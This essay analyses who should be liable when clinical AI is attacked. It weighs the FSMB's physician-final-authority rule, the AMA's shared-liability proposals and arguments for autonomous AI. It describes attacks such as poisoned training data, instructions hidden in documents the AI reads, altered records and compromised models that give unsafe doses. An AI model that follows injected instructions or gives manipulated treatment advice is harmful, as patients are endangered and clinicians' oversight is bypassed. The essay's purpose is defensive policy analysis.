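| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, once it applies | Developers | Means to monitor, reject and stop the AI |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Yes, once it applies | Developers | Resistance to attacks |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Yes, once it applies | Hospitals | Competent overseers, monitoring and logs |
| US device security law | Yes | Device manufacturers | Plans for security flaws, updates |
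| FDA guidance | No | Device manufacturers | Ways to meet the law |
| HIPAA Security Rule | Yes | Hospitals and others that handle patient data | Protection of patient information |
| California's 2026 law | Yes, from January 2027 | Health facilities | Clinicians' independent judgment |
| Health-sector security guidance | No | Mainly hospitals and suppliers | Security practice and incident response |

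None of these texts appears to require proof that clinicians can catch manipulated outputs. The FDA's guidance on human factors comes closest, because it recommends that manufacturers test whether typical users can do critical tasks safely. If a developer's threat model counts a doctor's review as a defence against false outputs, a regulator could extend this idea by asking for an experiment like Barrit and colleagues' on that product, to show how often the defence works.

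### The case for the physician's final authority

In April 2024, the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), which represents the bodies that license and discipline US doctors, published a policy on AI. Ashoo quotes its statement that the physician is "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and must answer for any harm it causes. The FSMB accepts that physicians may be unable to explain how a complex system reached its recommendation, but says they must still interpret the output and justify their decisions.

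There is a good case for this rule. A medical board can suspend a doctor's licence but has no such power over a software company. The doctor is also often the only person involved who can examine the patient, and she has more reason to do so if she is accountable for the result. When a developer, a hospital and a doctor share responsibility, each may assume that another has checked.

The rule also limits what an attacker can do, because a compromised AI has no authority to treat anyone until a physician agrees, however high its confidence score. If a hospital let the AI overrule its doctors whenever that score was high, anyone who could alter the score could have patients treated without a doctor's agreement.

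The policy ties having the final say to taking the blame, but an attack can separate the two. A doctor can keep the final say without being to blame for everything she fails to detect. Almost none of the physicians in Barrit and colleagues' experiment suspected manipulation. The threat of punishment might have made them more careful, but they still would have had no way to examine a patient or repeat a blood test.

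The American Medical Association (AMA), the main US physicians' organisation, objected to the policy. Its representative, Jesse Ehrenfeld, told Law360 that the FSMB wanted physicians to be "solely liable" for harm, whereas the AMA believed in shared liability. The sentence that Ashoo quotes is not quite that strong, since a physician can be "ultimately" responsible while a court also holds a developer liable. Glenn Cohen, a health law professor at Harvard, was surprised by the emphasis on physicians. He suggested that hospitals should bear some liability if they buy or introduce AI badly, and also pointed to developers.

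KFF reports that in October 2026 the FSMB convened a group to draft recommendations on AI that diagnoses or prescribes with little or no direct supervision. If no physician reviews a prescription, it is unclear which physician the 2024 rule would hold accountable. The recommendations won't be binding, though state boards and legislators may use them. *AMA and FSMB Release Proceedings on Accountability and Responsibility for AI* (2026) announces a report from the two organizations' joint forum on oversight and liability.

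### The case against clinician review as the failsafe

Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that "clinician in the loop" shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors and can't be relied on as a failsafe. The approach comes from engineering. In medicine, it assumes that people already at the limits of their time and attention can care for patients and also reliably catch the errors of complex software.

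Giorgetti and colleagues describe how this could go wrong without any bad intent. A clinic introduces an AI for detecting sepsis early that research has found to be better and faster than people. Physicians now only review its suggestions, and because that is quick, the clinic gives them more patients. They then have so little time for each output that most simply accept it. If a patient is harmed, the physician is the obvious person to blame, although the clinic set the workload and somebody else built the AI. Giorgetti and colleagues borrow the term "liability sponge" for a human who absorbs the legal blame for a machine's mistakes.

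An attack strengthens this argument because the attacker may exploit a flaw that the doctor can neither see nor repair. The developer also has less financial reason to fix the flaw if the law treats the doctor's review as the safeguard.

The AMA took a similar view in an issue brief from late October 2026, which assigned separate responsibilities to physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy AI. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports the brief's argument that physicians shouldn't be expected to prevent clinical AI from harming patients when so much of its development and deployment is outside their control. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the brief also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, which make one party to a contract cover another's legal costs.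 A developer could use such a clause to pass its liability to the hospital, even where the law was meant to hold the developer liable.

A separate AMA framework, from 13 October, covers AI that performs clinical functions itself. According to Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, it bases accountability on each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent or reduce harm. This is a sensible test for attacks because it focuses on who could have stopped them. None of it is binding, and the AMA represents physicians, who benefit if others carry more of the liability.

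The policy the AMA's House of Delegates adopted on 9 November doesn't fully match the October test. NewsBreak reports that it would protect physicians who decline to follow AI and make vendors, manufacturers or distributors liable when a defective product harms a patient. Suppose an intruder uses a stolen hospital password to change a patient's kidney result, and the AI correctly calculates a dangerous dose from it. The product isn't defective, and the doctor who accepts the dose hasn't declined anything, so neither part of the policy clearly protects her. The October test handles this case better because it would hold the hospital responsible for the passwords it controlled.

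The AMA also wants regular audits of clinical AI. TechTarget's *AMA takes aim at AI prior auth* describes a policy of yearly reviews, with additional audits that a significant change to a model, its training data or clinical guidelines could trigger. An attacker's secret change to a model won't trigger an audit, so the yearly review may be the first chance to find it.

Toro-Tobon and colleagues and the AMA both argue against making a doctor's review the last defence and then holding the doctor responsible when it fails. Neither argument shows that the review is useless. In the intensive care simulation, physicians who had already examined the patient stopped most of the unsafe doses.

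### The case for AI without a physician's control

In August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in *JAMA* that both sides may be defending a check that makes care worse. They expect AI alone to outperform physicians, including those who use AI, in taking histories, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatments and managing chronic disease. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports their prediction that autonomous AI could be ready for some clinical work by 2030.

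Emanuel and colleagues rely mainly on a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Combining people and AI improved results when the people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding a person made its results worse. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), for example, reports that GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 76% for physicians who used it. They attribute this partly to algorithm aversion, a tendency, strongest in experts, to reject a computer's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. They add that physicians may lose skill as they rely on AI. TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* quotes their expectation that the gap between physicians and AI "will likely widen".

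The evidence has limits, several of which they acknowledge. Almost all of it comes from written cases and simulations. They make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians. Two of the four also have a financial interest, since Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. But many of the studies used models that are now out of date, which probably makes AI look worse than it currently is.

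The evidence includes almost nothing on systems under attack. The comparisons that Medical Economics and epocrates describe all tested AI that was working as its developers intended. Emanuel and colleagues concede that adversarial testing shows language models to be unpredictable in some circumstances, but this understates how easily injected instructions produced unsafe advice in Lee and colleagues' tests.

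During an attack, a doctor can help only if she stops following the AI, and the physicians in Barrit and colleagues' study mostly didn't know that they should. The 106 experiments therefore may not support keeping the doctor involved during an attack, even though they found that people helped when they were better than the AI, and almost any doctor is better than an AI manipulated to cause harm.

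Still, attacks would have to be common before physicians' involvement raised average accuracy. Suppose that, without an attack, AI alone treats 92 of every 100 patients correctly and physicians with AI treat 76 correctly. In attacked cases, AI alone is always wrong, while physicians are right 25% of the time, as they were with the hostile chatbot. Physicians' involvement would then raise average accuracy only if attacks affected more than 39% of cases. If each error in an attacked case did ten times as much harm as an ordinary error, the threshold would fall to about 6%, which is still far more than most hospitals are likely to face. These figures come from different tasks, so the result is only a rough guide.

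I don't think this settles the matter, because the number of attacks isn't fixed. Removing the physician makes each attack more likely to succeed, which makes attacking more attractive. One compromised model could also give the same bad treatment to thousands of patients, with no physician to question why they were getting worse.

For some tasks, approval gates, dose rules and random checks may contain an attack better than a tired doctor can, as a supporter of autonomous AI could reply. But a hospital also needs people who can treat its patients once it switches the AI off. If physicians lose skill when they work with AI, as Emanuel and colleagues argue, they would presumably lose more when they don't do the work at all. Their evidence on deskilling is also a reason to worry about outages.

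### Who can detect, prevent and pay

The three positions disagree most directly about detecting bad advice. The FSMB's policy depends on physicians being able to recognise it. Toro-Tobon and colleagues doubt they can do this reliably, and Emanuel and colleagues think physicians' attempts do more harm than good because physicians also reject good advice. All three treat detection as one ability, but it varies a great deal with the kind of attack.

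The next table applies the AMA's October test to several attacks. The answers are inferences and do not come from the AMA.

| What the attacker does | Who could best prevent it | Who could best notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Poisons the training data | The developer, or whoever supplied the data | The developer or hospital, by testing the model |
| Hides instructions in a document the AI reads | The developer and the hospital, by limiting what the AI can do | The clinician, if the advice conflicts with the patient's condition |
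| Alters results in the hospital's records | The hospital | The clinician, with a fresh measurement |
| Alters a scan before anyone reads it | The hospital and the scanner's manufacturer | The hospital, if the scanner signs its images |
| Uses a doctor's stolen login | Mainly the hospital | The hospital, from unusual activity |

Clinicians are best placed to notice some of these attacks, but almost never to prevent them. Making physicians pay for all of them would therefore put most of the financial pressure on the people who can do least about the cause. Making vendors pay for all of them would have a similar fault, because a hospital that is careless with passwords would have little reason to improve.

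*AI liability*, an opinion piece, proposes that developers answer for the integrity of their datasets, health systems for cybersecurity and staff training, and clinicians for checking outputs in proportion to the risk. This division seems broadly right, but a patient may not be able to find out which of them failed, especially if the logs are missing.

EU law will soon make it easier to claim against developers of defective software. A revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If a defective product injures someone, the manufacturer's liability is not reduced even if a third party contributed to the harm, so a developer that sold insecure software couldn't avoid liability by blaming the hacker. If the product was sound and the hospital's own security failed, the patient would have to claim against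 the hospital under national law instead.

Where several parties are at fault, some legal systems let the patient recover full damages from any one of them, who can then claim a share from the others. Like the FSMB's approach, this has the advantage that the patient needs to sue only one party, but it doesn't leave that party paying the full amount. Giorgetti and colleagues warn, however, that the human may still bear a larger share than her part in the decision justifies.

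To decide how responsible the doctor was, a fair court would need to ask what she could have checked and whether the hospital gave her time to check it. A doctor who ignored a laboratory result that contradicted the AI had a chance to protect the patient, but she had no such chance if an attacker had also falsified that result and nothing about the patient looked wrong.
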